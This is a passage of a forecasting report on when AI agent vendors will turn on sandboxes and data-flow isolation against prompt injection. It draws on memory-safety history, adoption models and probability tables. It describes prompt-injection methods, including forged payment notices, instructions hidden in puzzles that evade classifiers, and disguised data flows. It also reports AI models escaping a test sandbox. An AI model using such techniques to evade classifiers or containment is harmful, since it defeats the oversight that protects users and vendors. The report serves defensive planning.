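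The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls an earlier version of this comparison misleading. The comparison has a serious weakness, because employees differ from one another, while every copy of an agent has the same flaws, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many others. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, add that people tend to stop and reconsider when something seems wrong. They say nobody knows how much of the models' weakness comes from their design and how much from their training.

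A cap on refunds is a rule enforced by code, so even OpenAI's comparison leads to some isolation. OpenAI has also deployed a feature called Safe Url, which tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then asks the user or blocks the transfer. This suggests vendors may adopt checks on particular data flows long before they track all of an agent's data.

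### Models improve, and agents are young

Newer AI models resist attacks much better than older ones, whereas C did not become safer while its users waited. A vendor can therefore delay isolation and still report progress every few months, which Microsoft could not do with an unprotected version of Windows. This is probably the strongest reason to expect data-flow isolation to be adopted later than the history of memory safety suggests.

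The progress may not last. Red Hat points out that a classifier usually has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that only the larger model can solve. Isolation may also reduce task completion less in better models, which would weaken one of vendors' main reasons to delay adopting it.

AI agents are newer than most software written in C and C++, which favours earlier adoption of isolation. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod consider it infeasible to replace all the C and C++ in use, but companies have been building agents for only a few years and rebuild them often. Vendors can also update a cloud agent for every customer at once, so there is no real equivalent to the years Windows users took to replace old machines.

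That advantage could shrink as customers connect agents to more tools. In the 1990s, Microsoft let websites in Internet Explorer use Windows components through ActiveX, with little protection beyond a prompt asking the user to approve. One component could install a certificate that made the computer trust an attacker's websites. Unmitigated Risk argues that companies are now connecting agents to other software with the same haste. If thousands of tools come to depend on unrestricted agents, adding limits later will break them, as stricter memory protections broke old programs.

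### Could AI break through the isolation?

All of this assumes that isolation works once a vendor turns it on. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod warn that developers are using flawed mechanisms from earlier decades to contain AI that can find security flaws. In April, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) described how Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure that thousands of developers had missed. Three months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test sandbox.

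Adding more layers may help less than it seems. An attacker who can find a flaw in any layer with a week of computing needs only about four weeks to get through four. The blog post quoted by LWN makes this point about AI agents, calling a stack of such layers "an iterated version of the same problem".

The best reply is that an isolation layer can be far smaller than the software it confines. Security engineers have long wanted the code that enforces a policy to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. If the layer is small enough, they can go beyond testing and prove mathematically that it follows its specification. A simple program checks each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. AI progress helps attackers find flaws, but it also makes AI better at writing these proofs, which can help defenders rule flaws out.

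Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod give the example of proving that a hypervisor securely contains an untrusted AI. Such a proof needs exact descriptions of the processor, the programming language and the tools that turn source code into a running program. Some of these descriptions exist, but each took a large group of researchers many years to write. Stronger hypervisors are therefore likely to arrive gradually.

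A proof also covers only what its specification includes, so it would not have stopped the upload from Claude Cowork, because the upload went to an approved address. Attackers who can steal money through permitted actions have little reason to break a hypervisor.

The risk that an AI will escape its sandbox is a reason to strengthen containment rather than return to guardrails, because an AI that can break a hypervisor could probably get past a classifier too. But the risk also means that a sandbox that is on by default may protect users less in a few years than it does today.

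### Which way each difference moves the date

The table compares each difference with what the memory-safety record alone would suggest.

| Difference | Containment | Data-flow isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No exact test for a harmful instruction | Little effect | Later for general assistants |
| Isolation rules out some tasks | Slightly later | Later |
| Models get better at resisting attacks | Slightly later | Later |
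| Models get better at planning under rules | Little effect | Earlier |
| Agents are young and vendors update them often | Earlier | Earlier |
| AI finds flaws in isolation layers | Earlier, but with less protection | Little effect |

The way protections spread transfers best from memory safety to agents. Developers rarely turn on a protection that takes work or breaks their products, but they readily accept one that comes with their tools. The ten-year median transfers less well, because some protections had to wait for new processors and for other companies to rebuild old programs. Containment should take less time. For data-flow isolation, the differences from memory safety partly cancel out, and adoption depends on the product. An agent that only pays invoices could have it in well under ten years, while a general assistant might never have it as its main defence if guardrails keep improving.

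## Making a dated forecast

People can score a forecast only if they agree beforehand on what would make it true. "Agents will be isolated by 2030" is too vague, because a vendor that ships an optional sandbox and a critic who finds it switched off could both claim to be right. People can use release notes and published policies to check whether four narrower events have happened.

1. Most major coding agents, newly installed on a user's own computer, run shell commands under limits on files and network connections that the operating system enforces.
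2. Most major agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build their own agents, include data-flow isolation as a documented option, even an experimental one.
3. Most major assistants that combine private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with outsiders have data-flow isolation on by default.
4. A major AI developer bases its decisions to release agents mainly on isolation. It would ship an agent that did badly on guardrail tests if the isolation held, and hold back an agent whose isolation failed.

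There is no sign that any of the four had happened by early December 2026. A looser version of the first has already happened in the cloud, where Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot run agents in separate machines or containers, though with different network limits.

### How close each event is

A forecast that uses the word "most" needs a fixed list of products. For coding agents, a reasonable list is Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot and Google's Antigravity. Codex and Cursor have the sandbox on by default, while Claude Code and Copilot have it off. The blogger DeepakNess quotes Google's documentation as saying that Antigravity's sandboxing is "currently disabled by default, but this may change in future releases". That quotation may be out of date, so a forecaster should check Antigravity first. If Google now has the sandbox on by default, three of the five do, and the first event may already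 have happened.

The code editor Zed also has its sandbox on by default. Adding it makes the count three out of six, still not a majority. With either list, one more vendor turning its sandbox on by default could create a majority.

That vendor would have to restrict network access as well as file access. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, Copilot's sandbox allows outgoing internet connections unless the user blocks them. If GitHub turned the sandbox on with these settings, a hijacked agent could still send a customer list to an attacker, though in the command-line version a proxy keeps the real Git credentials out of the sandbox. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* still describes agent sandboxing in the VS Code editor as a preview, and as experimental on Windows, so Microsoft is less likely to turn it on by default there soon.

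In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which is a guardrail rather than isolation. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them and the classifier.

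The study compares a classifier with a person clicking through prompts and leaves out the sandbox, which can run alongside either. The study still matters for the forecast because auto mode now reduces prompts without a sandbox, and fewer prompts had been one of the sandbox's main attractions. There is still a security reason to use a sandbox, because the classifier misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks, and it missed 7% of the attacks even after Anthropic strengthened it. Claude Code's release notes from 30 October to 10 November contain no mention of turning the sandbox on, though Anthropic added an optional setting that stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the project's folders.

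Large customers are pushing the other way. In September, GitHub (2026) previewed controls that let a company's administrators impose sandbox rules on Copilot in JetBrains editors, overriding users' own settings. The consultancy Thoughtworks had already called sandboxing "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement" in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026). If enough administrators require the sandbox, most professional users could have it while it stays off by default for everyone else.

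For the second event, a reasonable list is Microsoft's Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's Agent Development Kit, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and LangGraph. Only Microsoft's is known to qualify, through FIDES. Microsoft lists several limitations that explain why FIDES is still experimental. Approval requests do not show users the full reasoning behind a block, and the quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up. Microsoft also advises developers to skip FIDES if their agent has no consequential tools.

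The third event is much further away. The open-source agent platform OpenClaw, for example, does not even have containment on by default.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) offers an argument that the third event may never happen. It uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to a doctor but not to an employer. An attacker can misrepresent a flow, manipulate the norms or mix several flows. The forged notice in the invoice example misrepresents a flow by presenting the attacker's account as the printing firm's. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the norms will block legitimate flows too.

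This argument also applies to a rule that allows payments only to approved accounts, but the rule's mistakes are less dangerous. It blocks payment to the attacker's account regardless of the attacker's story, and also blocks payment to the printing firm's real new account. The argument therefore implies a lasting loss of function more than a failure of security. Many vendors may refuse to impose that loss on every user of a general assistant.

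The August decision is evidence against an early date for the fourth event. Anthropic spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user approving prompts, and made it the default because of the results. OpenAI sandboxes Codex by default but regards training and alignment as the foundation.

### From new agents to agents in use

A change in how developers build agents takes time to show up among the agents people use. Let *s* be the share of newly built agents that use isolation, and *A* the share of all agents in use that do. The total number of agents grows at a yearly rate *g*, and agents retire at a yearly rate *d*. Builders have to supply enough new agents to cover both growth and replacement, which comes to (*g* + *d*) times the total each year. The new agents move the overall share towards their own, and the overall share moves faster when the gap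 is wide or when new agents make up more of the total:

d*A*/d*t* = (*g* + *d*)(*s* − *A*).

Suppose 1,000 agents are in use and 100 of them have isolation, so *A* is 10%. In one month, builders add 20 agents, half with isolation, and five typical agents go out of use, of which 0.5 on average have isolation. That leaves 109.5 agents with isolation out of 1,015, or 10.8%. The formula gives the same answer, because 2% of the gap between 50% and 10% is 0.8 percentage points.

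The share of new agents, *s*, probably follows an S-curve. A few builders switch first, then many switch within a short period, and the last ones take years. A common formula for this is

*s*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *M* is the level at which the share settles, *t*₀ is the date when it reaches half that level, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The rise from 5% to 95% of the final level takes about 5.9/*k* years.

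Google (2024) simulated a similar transition for memory-safe languages, with numbers close to those of Android and other Google projects. The simulated code base doubles every six years, vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, and new code moves to safe languages along an S-curve over ten years. The growth rate *g* is therefore ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 per year. If nobody retires any code, *d* is zero. When *s* rises steadily, *A* trails it by 1/(*g* + *d*), or about 8.7 years.

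Google does not say where on the curve the ten years begin and end. If they cover the rise from 5% to 95%, and none of the code is safe at the start, the formula gives a code base that is 41% memory-safe at the end. The code base is then about 3.2 times its original size, so it contains 87% more unsafe code than at the start. New code becomes half memory-safe after five years, and the whole code base after about 11.5. The gap is 6.5 years rather than 8.7 because *s* levels off instead of rising steadily.

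Vulnerabilities still fell in Google's simulation because most of the unsafe code was old and had few bugs left. Agents don't become safer with age in this way, because their weakness is in how the model processes text.

Agents are replaced much faster than operating-system code. If their number doubles every year and each lasts 18 months on average, *g* is 0.69 and *d* is 0.67, so the lag is 1/(0.69 + 0.67), or about 0.7 years. Both inputs are assumptions, since nobody publishes good figures for the number or lifetime of agents, but even large errors matter little. If the number doubles every two years and agents last three, the lag is still only about 1.5 years. A company that has stopped adding agents and keeps each for five years would have a lag of five years, but such a company would be unusual today. The date when most agents in use have isolation therefore depends mainly on when builders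 switch to it.

The formula assumes that nobody changes an agent after building it, and that agents with and without isolation go out of use at the same rate. A vendor can make the first assumption false by updating every copy at once, but vendors often keep existing users' settings. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, people who had pinned another mode kept it.

Users can also turn a protection off. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic says that, by default, this mode also lets a command that failed inside the sandbox run again outside it without a prompt. If the sandbox became the default under these rules and habits stayed the same, about a quarter of sessions would have an unguarded way out. With 90% of sessions sandboxed by default, only about 68% of all sessions would then have a firm boundary (0.9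 × 0.75). A sandbox that interrupts people's work can add to the problem. DeepakNess turned off Antigravity's sandbox after finding that it constantly asked for the same repair command.

### Three cases for data-flow isolation

The date of the third event depends on cost, developer effort, incidents and rules. The table presents three cases, each with different assumptions about these factors. It covers only assistants that have access to private data, read untrusted text and can communicate externally. The weights and dates are judgements.

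| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Attacks rarely succeed, so few customers reach the break-even loss | Better planning recovers most lost tasks by about 2030 | Isolation loses almost no tasks by 2028 |
| Developer effort | Developers label most tools by hand | Large vendors label their own tools | Most tools supply labels in a common format |
| Incidents | Small thefts and researchers' demonstrations | One very costly theft | A wave of thefts that users blame on one vendor |
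| Rules | Regulators accept classifiers | Large buyers require isolation for risky work | A binding standard requires code-enforced limits |
| Share of new assistants, final level | 30% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Time from 5% to 95% of that level | 15 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| Half of new assistants | Never | Start of 2033 | Middle of 2029 |
| Half of assistants in use | Never | Late 2033 | Early 2030 |
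| Weight | 65% | 25% | 10% |

The slow case is the most likely because it only requires present trends to continue. Guardrails keep improving, vendors add isolation to a few risky actions, and general assistants go without it. The fast case requires several things to happen within about two years, although they are related. A wave of thefts would make a binding standard more likely and give tool makers a reason to agree on labels.

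The speed at which assistants are replaced makes little difference to the choice between these cases. It would matter a lot if assistants lasted as long as Android's code. At Google's growth rate, and with no assistants retired, isolation in the fast case would not reach half of the assistants in use until late 2035, more than six years after it reached half of new ones.

In the middle case, the third event happens almost eight years after CaMeL. That is somewhat shorter than the ten-year median for memory protections, because builders replace agents quickly. The history of memory protections also suggests a large chance that the event never happens, since some of the most ambitious protections never became mainstream defaults.

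### Dates and probabilities

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, made in December 2026. The last column gives a date range for each event, starting when the event has a 25% chance of having happened and ending when that chance reaches 75%. An extra row covers a weaker version of the third event, in which a single major product turns on data-flow isolation by default for a narrow job such as paying invoices.

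| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | 25% to 75% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sandboxes on by default in most coding agents | 50% | 85% | 95% | Mid-2027 to early 2029 |
| 2. Data-flow isolation offered in most frameworks | 25% | 75% | 90% | End of 2027 to end of 2030 |
| 3, weaker version. On by default in one narrow product | 15% | 60% | 85% | Mid-2028 to 2033 |
| 3. On by default in most assistants with the risky combination | 1% | 10% | 35% | 2033 to never |
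| 4. Release decisions rest mainly on isolation | 2% | 10% | 25% | 2035 to never |

The first estimate comes from counting vendors. Suppose that by the end of 2027 there is a 25% chance that Anthropic turns on Claude Code's sandbox, a 30% chance that Google does so for Antigravity, and a 15% chance for Copilot, which would also need network limits. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one change would be

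1 − (0.75 × 0.70 × 0.85) ≈ 55%.

The vendors watch one another and face the same customers and rules, so they are likely to make similar decisions at about the same time. That makes it less likely that at least one will make the change than if they decided independently. OpenAI or Cursor could also loosen an existing default. Rounding down to 50% allows for both possibilities. The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, which is a reason to expect some movement shortly before then.

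The second event requires two more of the five frameworks to add data-flow isolation. If each of the remaining four has a 25% chance of adding it by the end of 2027, the chance that at least two do is 26%. If each has a 40% chance by the end of 2028, the chance rises to 52%. This event is easy to bring about because an experimental module counts even if hardly anyone turns it on.

For the third event, the estimates come directly from the weights of the three cases. The estimate is 10% by the end of 2030, because the fast case reaches half of new assistants before then. Adding the middle case raises it to 35% by the end of 2035. Real outcomes will fall between the cases, so the estimates should rise gradually rather than jump in 2029 and 2033.

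The fourth event is the hardest to put a date on, because it requires a developer to trust isolation more than its own tests of the model, and no isolation design covers everything an agent might do wrong. It could happen first for coding agents, where containment is strongest, so it need not come after the third event.

The next table shows how the forecast for the third event would change if one input changed. Each row gives new weights for the three cases, and these weights are also judgements.

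| Change | Slow | Middle | Fast | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| A wave of thefts by the end of 2028, blamed on one vendor | 40% | 35% | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| A binding standard requires code-enforced limits on data | 50% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Isolation loses almost no tasks | 55% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 45% |
| Real attacks succeed a tenth as often as now | 80% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
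| The number of agents doubles every two years, and each lasts three | 65% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 35% |

A wave of thefts moves the date most, and a large fall in the success rate of real attacks delays it most. A tenfold fall would also make a wave of thefts less likely. How fast builders replace agents does not affect the event, because the event concerns what new products do by default. Slower replacement delays coverage of the agents in use by only about nine months.

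A forecaster can check such a table for consistency. Say the overall estimate for 2035 is 35%, and a wave of large thefts has a 30% chance and would raise it to 60%. The estimate without one then has to be about 24%, because 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 24% is about 35%. Anyone who thinks 24% is too low should raise the overall estimate too.

### Signs that should change the forecast

The most useful signs are dated, public and hard to fake. A changed default is all three, because it affects users, who complain if it breaks their work.

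| Sign | Where it would appear | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Copilot or Antigravity limits files and network for new users by default | Release notes and settings pages | The first event has probably happened |
| A draft standard for the Cyber Resilience Act names sandboxes as part of a secure default | EU standards bodies | First event earlier |
| Microsoft removes the experimental label from FIDES or treats unlabelled tools as untrusted | Agent Framework releases | Second and third events earlier |
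| The Model Context Protocol adopts a common label format | The protocol's specification | Second and third events earlier |
| Authorities publish totals for successful attacks on agents | EU incident reports | Third event, in either direction |
| Insurers or large buyers refuse agents that lack code-enforced payment limits | Contracts and policy terms | Weaker version of the third event earlier |
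| Strong adaptive attackers almost never succeed against ordinary agents | Independent tests | Third and fourth events later |
| A developer ships an agent despite poor guardrail results because its isolation held | System cards and release policies | The fourth event has probably happened |

Microsoft's default for unlabelled tools is especially worth watching because reversing it would bring complaints from developers, which a vendor would accept only if it were preparing the feature for ordinary use. If Microsoft instead leaves FIDES experimental through 2027, the second event could still happen, but the third would look less likely.

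Another research design that stops every attack on AgentDojo should hardly change the forecast, because several designs already do. A demonstrated attack on a real product should change it more if customers lost money and the vendor changed a default in response. A sandbox escape should lower confidence in how much containment protects people, but it might make the first event happen sooner if vendors respond by strengthening their sandboxes and turning them on.

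### Mistakes that make adoption look faster

Forecasters can easily mistake an announcement for use. GitHub previewed Copilot's local sandbox in June, but the sandbox was still off by default in November. A forecaster who dated adoption from the preview would have been at least five months early.

Readers can mistake an optional limit for a default one, even in the vendor's own instructions. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that turning on VS Code's sandbox does not block outgoing connections, and that blocking them requires a separate setting. A survey that asked companies whether they "use sandboxing" would count agents that can send data anywhere. It should instead ask which limits are active in a new session.

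The choice of denominator can also change the answer. Google (2022) reported that about 21% of the new native code in Android 13 was in Rust, with the rest in C and C++. But most of the new code in that release was memory-safe, because the total also includes Java and Kotlin. A forecaster who switched from the first measure to the second could more than double the apparent rate of adoption. For agents, the shares of products, users and sessions that use isolation could differ just as much.

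Fitting an S-curve to one company's data is riskier still. Suppose Rust's share of Android's new native code rose from 21% in 2022 to 50% a year later. A curve through those two points would take about 4.4 years to rise from 5% to 95%. If Rust took two years to reach 50% instead, the curve would take about 8.9 years, so changing one date by a year doubles the estimate. Neither curve would describe a company without Google's money, control over Android or tools for connecting Rust to C++.

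The same applies to Microsoft and FIDES. Microsoft designed FIDES, owns the framework that includes it, and owns GitHub, whose server supplies some of the labels. If a second framework adopted data-flow isolation without those advantages, that would be much better evidence of how fast the rest of the industry will move.
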